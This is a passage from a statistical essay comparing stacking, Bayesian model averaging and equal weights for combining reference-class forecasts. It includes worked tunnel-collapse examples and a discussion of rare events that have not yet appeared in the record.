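The comparison covered seven methods: stacking with the log score, Breiman's stacking of point predictions, BMA, pseudo-BMA, pseudo-BMA+, and two ways of choosing a single model, by LOO score or by marginal likelihood.

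In the M-open version, where each candidate model used a single variable, stacking with the log score predicted better than all the other methods, even in small samples. BMA did about as well as pseudo-BMA. This design suits stacking because each candidate contains information that the others lack. Even so, no mixture of these candidates could match the truth. The real outcome depends on the sum of 15 effects, whereas a mixture treats each observation as if a single variable, drawn at random, had determined it.

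The M-closed version, where the largest candidate was the true model, tests whether stacking does harm when one candidate is right. Stacking was unstable in the smallest samples, but in large ones it gave nearly all the weight to the true model. Pseudo-BMA did too, but BMA did not. Geweke and Amisano prove more generally that if one of the models is true, the best mixture eventually consists of that model alone.

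Yao and colleagues also applied stacking to a yes-or-no outcome, which is closer to what reference classes predict. Many wells in Bangladesh contain arsenic, and the data record whether each of 3,020 households switched to a safer well. Eight models estimated a household's chance of switching from the distance to the nearest safe well, the arsenic level and two other facts. Stacking gave most of the weight to a model with flexible curves for distance and arsenic, but it gave 9 percent to a plain model with straight-line effects, even though the flexible model includes the plain one as a special case. Flexible curves tend to wobble at the edges of the data, and mixing in some of the plain model flattened a suspicious slope in the flexible model at short distances.

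The share-price data provide a harder test, because Geweke and Amisano could check whether weights chosen at the time would have worked. They used six models to forecast the daily return on the S&P 500 index from 1976 to 2005. The best single model finished 19 log points ahead of the next, which would give it odds of more than 100 million to 1 under BMA. Yet the best mixture of all six scored about 50 points higher than that model. Those weights were chosen in hindsight, but when Geweke and Amisano recomputed them every day using only earlier returns, the mixture lost 3 of the 50 points. Few forecasters of wars or inventions will have 7,324 cases, so for them this is mainly evidence that mixing can help, and weaker evidence that they could choose the weights well.

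Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide are more critical of stacking. In their comment published with Yao and colleagues' paper, they also tried it on their data with half the points at zero. With 50 observations, stacking still put too much weight on wiggly curves, though less than BMA did. Stacking needed about 80 observations to match their preferred modified form of BMA, while ordinary BMA needed about 120. They add that a model with a good log score may still be poor by other measures, such as the squared error of its central guess.

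This objection seems less serious for reference classes. A forecast of a yes-or-no event is a single probability, so it has no separate central estimate that could be inaccurate. If a mixture's expected log score is close to the best possible, its probabilities must on average be close to the true ones.

### What a stacking weight means

If the true rate in the tunnel example is 20 percent, class A's weight of 2/3 only shows where that rate lies between 10 and 40 percent. It is not the probability that class A is right, since both classes are wrong. With a true rate of 25 percent, the weights would approach one half each, and both classes would still be wrong.

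Smyth and Wolpert suggest that because the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, they can be viewed as a rough estimate, made from the data, of the models' posterior probabilities. But meeting those two conditions doesn't guarantee that weights behave like probabilities. The statistician Meng Li, in another comment on the paper by Yao and colleagues, argues that choosing weights for their predictive performance avoids the need to interpret them.

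The difference between stacking and BMA matters most when stacking gives a class no weight. Geweke and Amisano give a small example with three models and two cases. The first model gave the outcome a probability of 0.4 both times, the second gave 0.1 and then 1, and the third gave 1 and then 0.1. The first has the best log score on its own, −1.83 against −2.30 for each of the others, so BMA would give it the most weight, 44 percent. But an equal mixture of the second and third gave 0.55 both times. Any weight on the first model would lower that, so stacking gives it zero. The model with the best score can get zero weight only when there are at least three models.

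Stacking also gives no weight to class C, the one with an unknown rate, on the record of 100 tunnels. Class C has the best LOO score of the three classes, −51.0, by more than three points, and BMA gives it most of the weight. But the mixture of classes A and B scores −50.0 and gave every outcome a slightly higher probability than class C did, so stacking uses only those two. The forecasts are almost the same, at 19.5 percent for BMA and 20 percent for stacking. A planner who rejected class C because of its zero weight would be rejecting the best single class.

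Stacking can give no weight to a model whose forecasts are very similar to another's. A guide to the Stan software fits three models to the number of tools that ten Pacific island societies used. The first model uses only population size, the second adds how much contact the island had with others, and the third also lets the effect of population depend on contact. The third model predicts nearly the same numbers as the second. Pseudo-BMA gives it 19 percent of the weight, but stacking gives it zero because it adds nothing to the second model. The first model's weight rises from 2 percent under pseudo-BMA to 20 percent under stacking, because it makes different mistakes from the other two.

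For the same reason, adding duplicates doesn't change the mixture that stacking produces. If the planners enter class B under three names, the weights of the three copies add up to 1/3 and the forecast stays at 20 percent. The split among the copies is arbitrary, since every split gives the same mixture. In the primate milk example, entering one of the poor models ten times leaves the best model with 99 percent of the weight.

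A class's weight can therefore change a lot when we add or remove another class. Geweke and Amisano show that a model's positive weight may even drop to zero when another model is removed, if the two were useful only in combination.

A large weight also doesn't mean that a class contributes a lot. A planner can measure a class's contribution by removing it, choosing the best weights for the remaining classes and seeing how far the score falls. In the record of 100 tunnels, class A has two-thirds of the weight, but removing it lowers the score by only about one log point because class C can replace it. In the share-price data, three of the six models had positive weights. Removing the model with the largest weight lowered the score by 15.5 points, while removing the one with the smallest positive weight lowered it by 31.

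## Short records, equal weights and priors on the weights

Stacking estimates its weights from the record, so a short record can produce weights that are far from the best ones. In the example with ten cases, class A predicted better in six and class B in four, and stacking gave class A a weight of 0.65. If class A had predicted better in seven, its weight would have been 0.925.

### How far a single case moves the weights

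In a ten-case record, each case that switches from favoring one class to favoring the other moves the weight by 0.275, until the weight reaches 0 or 1. Suppose that cases arrive at random and class A does better on 60 percent of them, so that the best long-run weight is 0.65. More than a fifth of ten-case records would then give one class all the weight. With 100 cases, the estimated weight would typically be off by about 0.13, and reducing the typical error to 0.05 would take about 730 cases.

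An error in the weights matters only if it makes the forecasts worse. Forecasting with the best weight gives an expected log score of −0.578 per new case. Giving the two classes equal weight yields an expected −0.584, and stacking on ten cases yields −0.608. Stacking starts to score better than equal weights at about 80 cases.

But if the best weight were 0.9 instead of 0.65, stacking would beat equal weights with only ten cases. So the length of record a forecaster needs depends on how far the best weights are from equal, which nobody knows in advance.

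### When leave-one-out comparisons are unreliable

Stacking and pseudo-BMA+ both start from LOO scores, which have errors of their own. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) simulated 2,000 data sets for each setting, with 16 to 1,024 observations in each data set. They compared two regression models, one with an extra variable, and checked the difference in LOO scores against the difference on new data. They found three conditions that make the comparison unreliable.

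One problem arises when the models make similar predictions. The errors in the LOO difference are then skewed, and more data may not fix this. In some of the simulations, the LOO difference even tended to be high when the true difference was low. But the weights matter little when the forecasts are so close. If two reference classes give rates of 20 and 22 percent, the weights may be almost arbitrary, but the combined forecast will still fall between those rates.

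Another is that the models are misspecified and the data contain outliers. When Sivula and colleagues moved one observation's mean by 20 standard deviations, the LOO difference became biased, in a direction that depended on the situation. With yes-or-no outcomes, the counterpart of an outlier is an event to which a class gave a probability near zero. A class that gave 0.1 percent to an event that happened loses 6.9 points on that case, more than class A's whole lead over class B on the record of 100 tunnels. Sivula and colleagues advise checking and improving the models before comparing their scores.

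The third condition is a small data set, which Sivula and colleagues put at fewer than about 100 observations. The usual standard error of the LOO difference tends to be too small in such cases, and the Bayesian bootstrap did no better in their experiments than a simple normal approximation. Pseudo-BMA+ relies on that bootstrap to make its weights less extreme, so on a short record they are probably still too extreme.

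The usual standard error of one class's lead over another is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between their log scores, multiplied by the square root of the number of cases. In the ten-case example, class A leads by 0.8 points with a standard error of 2.5. If the same pattern continues for 100 cases, the lead is 7.7 points and the standard error 7.6, so even then class A is only about one standard error ahead.

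In a blog post about the paper, Aki Vehtari, one of its four authors, gave some rules of thumb as personal opinion. If the models fit reasonably well, there are more than 100 observations and the scores differ by more than 4 points, the standard error is probably a good guide. If the scores differ by less than 4 points, the standard error is a poor guide, but the possible loss is small. With fewer than 100 observations, Vehtari recommends caution or more data. The paper recommends averaging whenever no model is clearly the best.

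### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have known for decades that combining forecasts with estimated weights often works no better than weighting them equally. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) quotes their description of "the repeated finding that simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods".

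The most common explanation is estimation error. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis analysed a case in which equal weights were the best. In that case, estimated weights differ from equal weights only because of noise, which makes the forecasts slightly worse. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes the general choice as a trade-off between the bias of equal weights, which ignore real differences between forecasters, and the variance of estimated weights, which respond to chance.

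Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, point out that estimation error explains the puzzle only if the best weights are little better than equal weights. Suppose there are m forecasts and T past periods from which to estimate the weights. In the most favourable circumstances for estimation, estimated weights beat the simple average only if the simple average's mean squared error exceeds that of the best weights by more than a fraction (m − 1)/T. For three forecasts and 40 quarters, the threshold is 5 percent.

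Elliott and Liao looked for such gains in quarterly predictions of American GDP, collected from professional forecasters in a survey since 1968. They took all 6,648 sets of three forecasters who had predicted more than 40 of the same quarters. On new data, the simple average beat the estimated weights in about half of these sets. The forecasters were about equally accurate and tended to make the same mistakes, which leaves little room for better weights to improve the forecast. Elliott and Liao find that dropping some forecasters and averaging the rest works best when the possible gain is large.

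Equal weights can be exactly right even for forecasters who differ. For squared error, this happens when the sum of a forecaster's error covariances with all the forecasters, itself included, is the same for every forecaster. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) uses this condition as a diagnostic, pulling the estimated weights further towards equality the closer the errors come to meeting it. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives a similar result for mixtures of probability forecasts, under a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score but not the log score. It suggests that equal performance is a plausible default assumption when it is uncertain how the candidates compare.

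Instability is another explanation. If the best forecaster changes from one decade to the next, the estimated weights fit a past that has ended.

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, add that the usual statistical tests would often miss a real advantage of estimated weights over equal ones. In one of their simulations, the best weight on one of two forecasts was 0.25. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the test detected the difference less than half the time, under both squared error and the log score. Finding no significant difference between equal and estimated weights is therefore weak evidence that the best weights are equal. Their remedy is to fit the models and the weights together in one step, but fixed base rates have no parameters to fit.

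Recent results from public health are mixed. About 30 teams send flu forecasts to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which normally takes their unweighted median. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) compared that median with six schemes that weighted the teams by the exponential of their recent scores, much as pseudo-BMA does. In each of three seasons, at least one scheme beat the unweighted median both nationally and for the states, but not always the same one. In 2024–25, a weighted mean based on the previous two weeks had an error score 20 percent lower than the unweighted median's for national admissions. Two seasons earlier, its score was more than twice the unweighted median's, though some of that gap may come from using a mean instead of a median.

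Picking the best of six schemes after the season makes weighting look better than it is, since nobody could have known in advance which one to use. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may remain the best choice until one scheme does well consistently. *Forecasting continued increase in primary and secondary syphilis in the United States* also uses equal weights, because there were only five years of test data for each of 51 jurisdictions. By contrast, *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease* reports that weights based on all past predictions beat equal weights in every period examined.

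Estimated weights can also beat equal weights when the record is long and the method starts from the simple average. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, combined 119 forecasts of each of five American economic series. Their method adjusts the average only where a forecast's departures from it help predict the average's errors. It was more accurate than the simple average, but it had 480 months of data for estimating the adjustments.

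The puzzle is a good reason to start from equal weights, but they probably work less well for reference classes than for the forecasts in which it was found. Most of the evidence concerns forecasters who read the same news and make similar predictions. Two reference classes may give rates as different as 10 and 40 percent, and one may predict much worse than the other. Good weights can then improve the forecast more, as in the example where the best weight was 0.9.

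### Priors on the weights

A forecaster can also compromise by adding a term to the stacking objective that pulls the weights towards equality. A common choice is the logarithm of a Dirichlet prior on the weights. For two classes and a prior with both parameters equal to 2, that logarithm is ln w + ln(1 − w) plus a constant. In the ten-case example, the forecaster then maximises

6 ln(0.4 + 0.4w) + 4 ln(0.7 − 0.4w) + ln w + ln(1 − w).

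The weight on class A falls from 0.65 to 0.56. The same one-case change then raises it to 0.66 instead of 0.925.

The extra terms have the same effect as two imaginary cases. In one, class A gave the outcome a probability of 1 and class B gave it zero, and in the other the probabilities were reversed. Like real cases, they matter less as the record grows. If the ten cases repeat ten times, the weight is 0.63. The prior also keeps every class's weight above zero.

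The prior can also favour unequal weights. Venn's doctor, who gave lungs four times as much weight as birthplace, could use 1.6 ln w + 0.4 ln(1 − w), which is highest at 0.8 and still counts as two imaginary cases. If class A were the lung class, its weight after the ten cases would be 0.75. The doctor can thus start from medical knowledge and depart from it as cases accumulate.

Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, proposes a prior that depends on how much each model overfits. A model's optimism, oₖ, is the amount by which its log score on the data used to fit it exceeds its score on new data. The prior weights are proportional to exp(−oₖ), so a model that overfits more starts with less. The final weights minimise

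Σₖ wₖ ln(wₖ / vₖ) − Σᵢ ln Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ),

where vₖ is the prior weight and pₖ(yᵢ) is the probability that model k gives to case i after fitting all the data. The left-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final weights and the prior weights. The right-hand sum is the mixture's log score on the record, so the method rewards good mixtures, as stacking does, but penalises large departures from the prior.

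Classes with fixed rates have no parameters fitted to the record, so their optimism is zero and their prior weights are equal. The method gives class A a weight of 0.59 on the ten cases and 0.74 after the one-case change.

The next table compares the methods on the ten-case example. The last column assumes that class A does better on 60 percent of cases in the long run, and shows the expected log score per new case for a forecaster who sets the weights from ten random cases.

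| Weights | Weight on A | After the one-case change | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 0.65 | 0.925 | −0.608 |
| Pseudo-BMA+ | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.598 |
| Divergence-based | 0.59 | 0.74 | −0.592 |
| Stacking with the Dirichlet prior | 0.56 | 0.66 | −0.586 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.584 |

The comparison favours caution because the best weight, 0.65, is close to one half. If the best weight were 0.9, equal weights would score 0.044 below the best possible score, and stacking would score 0.023 below it without the Dirichlet prior and 0.024 with the prior. So the prior helps a good deal when the best weights are nearly equal and barely lowers the score when they aren't.

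Vassend's tests support the same conclusion. In a simulation with ten regression models and training samples of 10 to 200, stacking and the divergence-based method did equally well on large samples, but stacking did much worse on very small ones. The divergence-based weights also varied less between samples at every sample size. On twelve real data sets, with six machine-learning models to combine, the divergence-based method had the best log score on nine, counting a tie.

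The margins were small, however, with an average loss per case of 0.337 for the divergence-based method, 0.341 for stacking and 0.344 for Akaike-type weights. Vassend also writes that Akaike-type weights beat every form of stacking on the four smallest data sets, but the reported scores show this only for the two with fewer than 100 cases. None of the six methods compared on these data sets was a plain average, so the results do not show whether a forecaster with 65 cases should estimate weights at all.

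### Weights that vary with the kind of question

One class may be better for some kinds of question and worse for others. Suppose the ten cases are five metro tunnels and five road tunnels, and class A did better on four of the metro tunnels and two of the road tunnels. Stacking each group separately would give class A a weight of 1 for metro tunnels and 0.10 for road tunnels. Each of those weights comes from only five cases, so both are even less stable than the single weight of 0.65.

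Hierarchical stacking is a compromise between one set of weights and many. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, write the weight of class k for questions of kind j as

wⱼₖ = exp(αⱼₖ) / Σₗ exp(αⱼₗ), with αⱼₖ ~ normal(μₖ, σₖ).

The last class has α fixed at zero, so each α is the log odds of a class relative to the last one. All kinds of question share the mean μₖ, and σₖ controls how much the weights may differ between kinds. All kinds get the same weights when every σₖ is zero, and the method amounts to stacking each kind separately when every σₖ is very large. Yao, Pirš and colleagues also put priors on μ and σ, so that the data help determine how much to pool, and then average the weights over the posterior distribution.

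In a simplified version with the shared mean fixed at a weight of 0.65 and σ at 1, class A's most probable weight is 0.71 for metro tunnels and 0.58 for road tunnels, instead of 1 and 0.10. With ten times as many cases in the same proportions, the weights would be 0.86 and 0.33. The more cases a kind has, the further its weights move from the shared weights if its results differ.

Yao, Pirš and colleagues tried hierarchical stacking on data from Bangladeshi households deciding whether to switch wells. One of their five models predicted badly where arsenic levels were high, and the method gave it particularly little weight there. Only 7 percent of respondents had a high-school education or more. When the weights could vary without a prior, nearly all of them were close to 0 or 1, and the few highly educated households had a large effect on their own group's weights. The hierarchical prior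 pulled that group's weights towards those of the other groups.

Varying weights are useful when the new question differs from most of the record. If the record has 90 road tunnels and ten metro tunnels, and the new case is a metro tunnel, ordinary stacking weights mainly reflect how well the classes predict road tunnels. Stacking the metro tunnels separately would use only ten cases. Hierarchical stacking uses all 100 but gives the metro tunnels more influence. It still needs a reasonable number of cases of each kind, and Yao, Pirš and colleagues warn against letting the weights depend on many features.

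### Two hundred and fifty models and 20 counties

A forecaster who can easily generate candidate models may have more models than cases. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write 250 small statistical programs from a description of a forecasting problem, and kept the distinct ones that ran. The task was to predict a US county's expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods or wildfires. For each hazard, they fitted the programs to 20 counties and tested the combined forecasts on 10 others.

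| Hazard | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Test score, BMA | Test score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

The BMA weights show that a short record can be enough for the weights to concentrate. Concentration took about 100 cases in the tunnel example because each tunnel favoured one class only slightly. But programs that make very different assumptions about the size of losses can differ by many log points on 20 counties.

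Stacking spread the weight over two or three programs, but this made almost no difference to the test scores. The largest gap was 0.025, and ten counties are far too few to detect an effect of that size. In the flood example, the scores agree to three decimal places, probably because the two programs with positive weight made almost the same predictions for the test counties. If so, the split between them means little. The total of −370 is also no evidence that any of the programs predicted flood losses well, and weighting cannot make up for a list of poor candidates.

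Bhide and colleagues also added a penalty for moving away from the BMA weights, so the experiment did not test ordinary stacking. Choosing among so many programs with 20 cases did no visible harm, which is mildly reassuring. But the experiment gives no evidence that stacking forecasts better than BMA on records this short. Bhide and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't establish that the spread-out weights describe the real uncertainty.

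### A rule for choosing the weights

Before estimating anything, the forecaster should merge near-duplicate classes and allow for cases that aren't independent, such as tunnels dug by the same contractor.

The forecaster next compares the stacked mixture with an equal mixture. The stacked mixture always scores at least as well on the record, because the forecaster chose its weights to fit those cases. The Akaike criterion suggests discounting its lead by one log point for each weight estimated, so by one point for two classes and two for three. Stacking leads by only 0.06 points on the ten cases and by 0.7 on the record of 100 tunnels, and neither lead is large enough to justify abandoning equal weights.

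A more direct check is to leave out each case in turn, choose the weights from the rest and score the mixture on the missing case. Stacking then scores a total of −6.97 over the ten cases, which is worse than the equal mixture (−5.84) and even class B alone (−6.92).

The following rule is rough, but it fits the evidence and the calculations above.

- **Equal weights** are the default when stacking's lead over an equal mixture is smaller than the discount and nobody has a good reason from outside the record to prefer one class. This will cover most records of fewer than 100 cases, unless one class is much worse than the others.
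- **Judged weights** are better when the record is just as short but the forecaster knows something relevant about causes, as Venn's doctor did. The forecaster should write them down before looking at the scores, and can then use them as the centre of a Dirichlet prior.
- **Pseudo-BMA+** suits a record of several dozen cases with many classes, some of them clearly poor. It reduces the weight on the poor ones by scoring each class separately, without having to estimate a whole set of weights at once.
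- **Stacking** is the best choice when its lead exceeds the discount, which usually takes more than 100 cases or classes that do well on clearly different ones. The forecaster should include a weak prior, and use hierarchical stacking if the record has several kinds of question with a few dozen cases each.

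## When the event has never happened in the record

Suppose the planners also want to estimate the chance that the new tunnel will collapse during construction. They have 70 tunnels on file, and none collapsed. Three reference classes give collapse rates of 0.1, 1 and 5 percent, all invented for this example. Stacking gives all the weight to the 0.1 percent class, and would do so even if they had only one tunnel on file.

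### Why the lowest rate wins

The proof is short. Suppose class A gave every recorded outcome a higher probability than each of its rivals did. A mixture's probability for an outcome is a weighted average of the classes' probabilities, so it cannot exceed the highest of them, which is always class A's:

Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ) ≤ p_A(yᵢ) for every case i.

The two sides are equal only when class A has all the weight. Summing the logarithms over the cases therefore gives every other mixture a worse score than class A alone, however many cases there are.

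When no tunnel in the record has collapsed, every outcome is "no collapse", and a class with collapse rate q gave each one a probability of 1 − q. The class with the lowest rate therefore gave every outcome the highest probability, so stacking puts all the weight on that class.

A class can also get all the weight without having the lowest rate in every case. Geweke and Amisano show that, with two models, one gets all the weight exactly when the rival's probability for what happened, divided by its own, averages 1 or less over the record. Suppose half of the 70 tunnels carry metros and half carry water. Class A gives metro tunnels a 1 percent chance of collapse and water tunnels 3 percent, while class B gives them 4 and 1 percent. B's probability of no collapse divided by A's is 0.970 for metro tunnels and 1.021 for water tunnels. The average is 0.995, so class A gets all the weight, although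 class B was better on the water tunnels.

This happens because ln(1 − q) is very close to −q when q is small, so a mixture's total score is roughly minus its expected number of collapses. That number is 1.4 for class A and 1.75 for class B, so stacking selects class A.

Short records often produce such one-sided weights even when the outcomes vary. Vasnev and Pauwels (2013), in *Practical considerations for optimal weights in density forecast combination*, work out the case of two forecasts and two outcomes. If the forecasts' probabilities differ by at most 10 percent in relative terms, and all such differences are equally likely, stacking gives weight to both forecasts only 2.9 percent of the time. They also combined four models of whether the US Federal Reserve would raise, cut or hold interest rates. For the first 41 of 67 meetings, stacking gave all the weight to a model based on unemployment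 claims. Over the whole period, stacking's average log score was −0.88, slightly worse than the −0.86 for equal weights.

Vasnev and Pauwels recommend setting aside extra cases to train the weights, which helps when the leading model eventually does badly on some of them. But it does not help the planners, because every further tunnel that stays up favours the 0.1 percent class again.

### "It never happens"

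In *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018) study an extreme version of this problem. They ask how strongly a run of confirming cases supports a general law such as "all ravens are black". In one model the law has no exceptions, and in the other the share of confirming cases is unknown.

For the planners, the law is "tunnels never collapse". The class "never" gives every tunnel a zero chance of collapse, and its rival puts a uniform prior on an unknown collapse rate. After 70 tunnels without a collapse, the methods give these results.

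| Method | Weight on "never" | Chance that the next tunnel collapses |
|---|---|---|
| BMA, equal priors | 98.6% | 0.02% |
| Pseudo-BMA | 73% | 0.38% |
| Stacking | 100% | 0 |

The unknown-rate class on its own forecasts 1/72, or 1.4 percent.

In BMA, the "never" class has a marginal likelihood of 1 because it gave every observed outcome a probability of 1. The marginal likelihood of the unknown-rate class is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 70/71 = 1/71. The weight on "never" is therefore 71/72, and it approaches 1 as the record grows.

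For pseudo-BMA, the unknown-rate class predicts each tunnel from the other 69 and gives "no collapse" a probability of 70/71. Its LOO score is 70 ln(70/71), or −0.993, while the score for "never" is zero. The weight on "never" is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−0.993)), or 73 percent. Pseudo-BMA+ gives the same answer because, within each class, every tunnel has the same score.

More tunnels barely change the pseudo-BMA weight. To see why, give the chance of no collapse a beta prior with parameters a and b. Here a counts imaginary tunnels that stayed up and b counts imaginary collapses. After n tunnels without a collapse, the LOO score of the unknown-rate class is

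n ln[(a + n − 1) / (a + b + n − 1)] = n ln[1 − b / (a + b + n − 1)].

As n grows, the logarithm approaches −b/n, so the total approaches −b. Each forecast gets closer to certainty, but there are more forecasts to add up, and the two effects cancel. The weight on "never" therefore approaches

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵇ) = eᵇ / (1 + eᵇ).

With a uniform prior, b is 1 and the limit is 73.1 percent. It is 62 percent when b is 0.5, 88 percent when b is 2 and 99.3 percent when b is 5. Gronau and Wagenmakers point out that, contrary to what many people assume, LOO weights can depend heavily on the prior even with unlimited data. When a and b are both 0.5, more confirming cases reduce the support for the law, and the weight on "never" falls from 67 percent after one tunnel to 62 percent after 70.

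BMA depends on the prior too. With a and b both equal to 0.5, it gives "never" 93.7 percent after 70 tunnels, instead of the 98.6 percent it gives with a uniform prior. The uniform prior is also very unfavourable to the unknown-rate class, because it implies that the first tunnel had an even chance of collapsing. If the planners instead update a uniform prior on 1,000 earlier tunnels, of which one collapsed, then a is 1,000 and b is 2. Both BMA and pseudo-BMA then give "never" only 53 percent after the 70 tunnels, because 70 cases are too few to distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of about one in 500. The earlier collapse has already refuted "never" as a law about all tunnels, so "never" could only apply to a newer kind.

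*Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) explains that the prior matters this much whenever the true rate is around 1/n or lower, where n is the number of cases. In its example, a forecaster expects a rate of about 0.1 percent and chooses a beta prior with that mean and a total of ten imaginary cases. About 96 percent of this prior's probability lies below 0.1 percent, much of it extremely close to zero. Even when the true rate was exactly 0.1 percent, the resulting intervals contained it only about 10 percent of the time. A planner should therefore check where most of a prior's probability lies, as well as its mean.

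### Two white swans

Gronau and Wagenmakers objected that LOO never becomes confident in a law that every case supports. Vehtari and colleagues replied that they do not recommend pseudo-BMA weights and that stacking has the opposite behaviour. If w is the weight on "never" and c is the probability below 1 that the unknown-rate class gives to each outcome, the stacking objective is

n ln[w + (1 − w)c].

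This is highest at w = 1 for any n and any prior.

They admit that ignoring the length of the record may look suspicious, but defend it on the grounds that cross-validation assumes the recorded cases represent future ones. If every recorded case favours the same model, then under that assumption every future case will too, so a longer record would add nothing.

They also concede that the assumption is poor here. If the true rate is small but not zero, the record will probably contain no events, although the future will contain some. LOO is therefore biased when the true rate is close to an extreme such as zero. They add that using existing data to represent future observations is especially risky with rare events.

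The planners' record of 70 tunnels without a collapse rules out little. If the true collapse rate were 1 percent, all 70 would still stay up 49 percent of the time. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) studies a rule that treats a rate as practically zero after a long enough run without events. A run is long enough if it would have at most a 5 percent chance of happening when the true rate equals a chosen tolerance. For a tolerance of 1 percent, this takes 299 cases. By the same standard, 70 cases rule out only rates above 4.2 percent.

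In a blog post, *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Vehtari was more doubtful about stacking and said it should not be trusted when all the observations are alike. The post compares the problem to estimating how common a rare disease is after testing hundreds of people and finding no cases. The answer then has to depend on prior information, and Vehtari would insist on a model of future cases that uses more than the record.

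In their rejoinder, Gronau and Wagenmakers imagine someone who has seen two swans, both white, and wants to know whether all swans are white. Stacking already gives all the weight to the general law that they are. Gronau and Wagenmakers ask whether predictions about the future should "disregard the possibility that the general law might fail."

For a forecaster, the answer is surely no, because two swans are no reason to risk a log score of minus infinity. Vehtari and colleagues' defence explains why stacking behaves this way, but it relies on the assumption they say is doubtful here. They also prefer the larger of two nested models when the scores are similar, partly because it is likely to be more cautious about rare events. In this example, the larger model is the unknown-rate class, so following their advice would also avoid a forecast of zero.

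The psychologist Danielle Navarro had complained that after many confirming cases and one exception, the Bayes factor completely rejects a nearly correct law in favour of an unknown rate. In the rejoinder, Gronau and Wagenmakers reply that one black swan does refute "all swans are white". They suggest that people who would still favour the law mean that almost all swans are white, which is a different model with a prior concentrated close to 1.

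The planners can add such a class, "almost never", with a prior worth 100 imaginary tunnels that stayed up and one that collapsed. With equal priors on the three classes, BMA gives "never" 62 percent of the weight, "almost never" 37 percent and the uniform class about 1 percent, and its forecast rises from 0.02 to 0.23 percent. Few engineers would believe "never", and if the planners drop it, BMA forecasts 0.6 percent. Dropping it also makes stacking's forecast defensible, at 0.6 percent, but stacking still puts all its weight on the class with the lowest rate, which is now "almost never".

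### Scoring cases that include events

The planners could add analogous cases in which the event sometimes happened. Suppose they add 30 mine shafts, three of which collapsed. If each class keeps its single rate of 0.1, 1 or 5 percent, the best mixture now forecasts 3 percent, the share of collapses in the 100 cases. But the forecast depends on how many shafts the planners chose to add. With another 30 shafts and three more collapses, it would be 4.6 percent.

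Avoiding this requires separate rates for shafts and tunnels in each class. The scores then show which class predicts shaft collapses well, but the planners have to assume that the same class also predicts tunnel collapses well, because nothing in the record tests this.

Statisticians often correct for differences between past and future cases by importance weighting, which counts a past case more heavily if cases like it will be more common in future. Yao, Pirš and colleagues warn that these weights can make the scores much noisier. The planners' problem is worse because the new project is a tunnel, so a full correction would give the shafts no weight and leave only 70 tunnels, none of which collapsed. Vehtari notes that predicting far beyond the observed data requires an explicit model of the future cases.

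A few events may not be enough, either. *Beta blocker cross-validation demo* (Vehtari, 2018) re-examines a trial in which 39 of 674 heart patients died in the control group and 22 of 680 died among those who took beta blockers. A simple model of the two death rates gives a 99 percent probability that the drug reduced the odds of death. But when Vehtari compared this model with one that ignores the treatment, the LOO scores differed by only 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.3, so even 61 deaths among 1,354 patients were too few for LOO to clearly separate the models.

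The explicit model was more informative because it assumed a constant death rate in each group, while LOO assumed only that future patients would resemble past ones. Relying on the model is reasonable in a randomised trial but harder to justify for a record that mixes tunnels with mine shafts.

### Scoring how close each case came

Recording how far each tunnel was from collapsing would give the planners more information than recording only whether it collapsed. *Survey Statistics* (2026) mentions Wang and Gelman's finding that random noise can swamp the differences between models in cross-validation, which they attributed partly to yes-or-no outcomes. Graded outcomes reduce this problem because two tunnels that both stayed up can still have different scores.

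Suppose the planners measured how far the ground sank above each tunnel and counted anything over 100 millimetres as a collapse. They represent each class with an exponential distribution, which makes larger movements increasingly rare. The distributions must have means of about 14, 22 and 33 millimetres to match the three collapse rates. If the ground above the 70 tunnels sank by 20 millimetres on average, the total log scores, calculated from the probability density of each measurement, are as follows.

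| Collapse rate | Mean movement | Log score on yes or no | Log score on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14 mm | −0.07 | −283.8 |
| 1% | 22 mm | −0.70 | −279.9 |
| 5% | 33 mm | −3.59 | −287.5 |

The 1 percent class now leads by almost four points, because the ground moved more than the 0.1 percent class predicted. The record still contains no collapse, but it no longer automatically favours the lowest rate. (The two columns of scores are not comparable with each other.)

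However, the forecast then depends on the shape of the distribution beyond the largest recorded movement. An exponential distribution with a mean of 20 millimetres gives a 0.67 percent chance of exceeding 100 millimetres. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, but a heavier tail, gives 0.94 percent. At 200 millimetres, the lognormal probability is about 16 times as high as the exponential one. Graded scores therefore work best when the event is a slightly worse version of something that has already happened. They are much weaker evidence if collapses have different causes from ordinary ground movement.

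### Priors on the weights, or BMA

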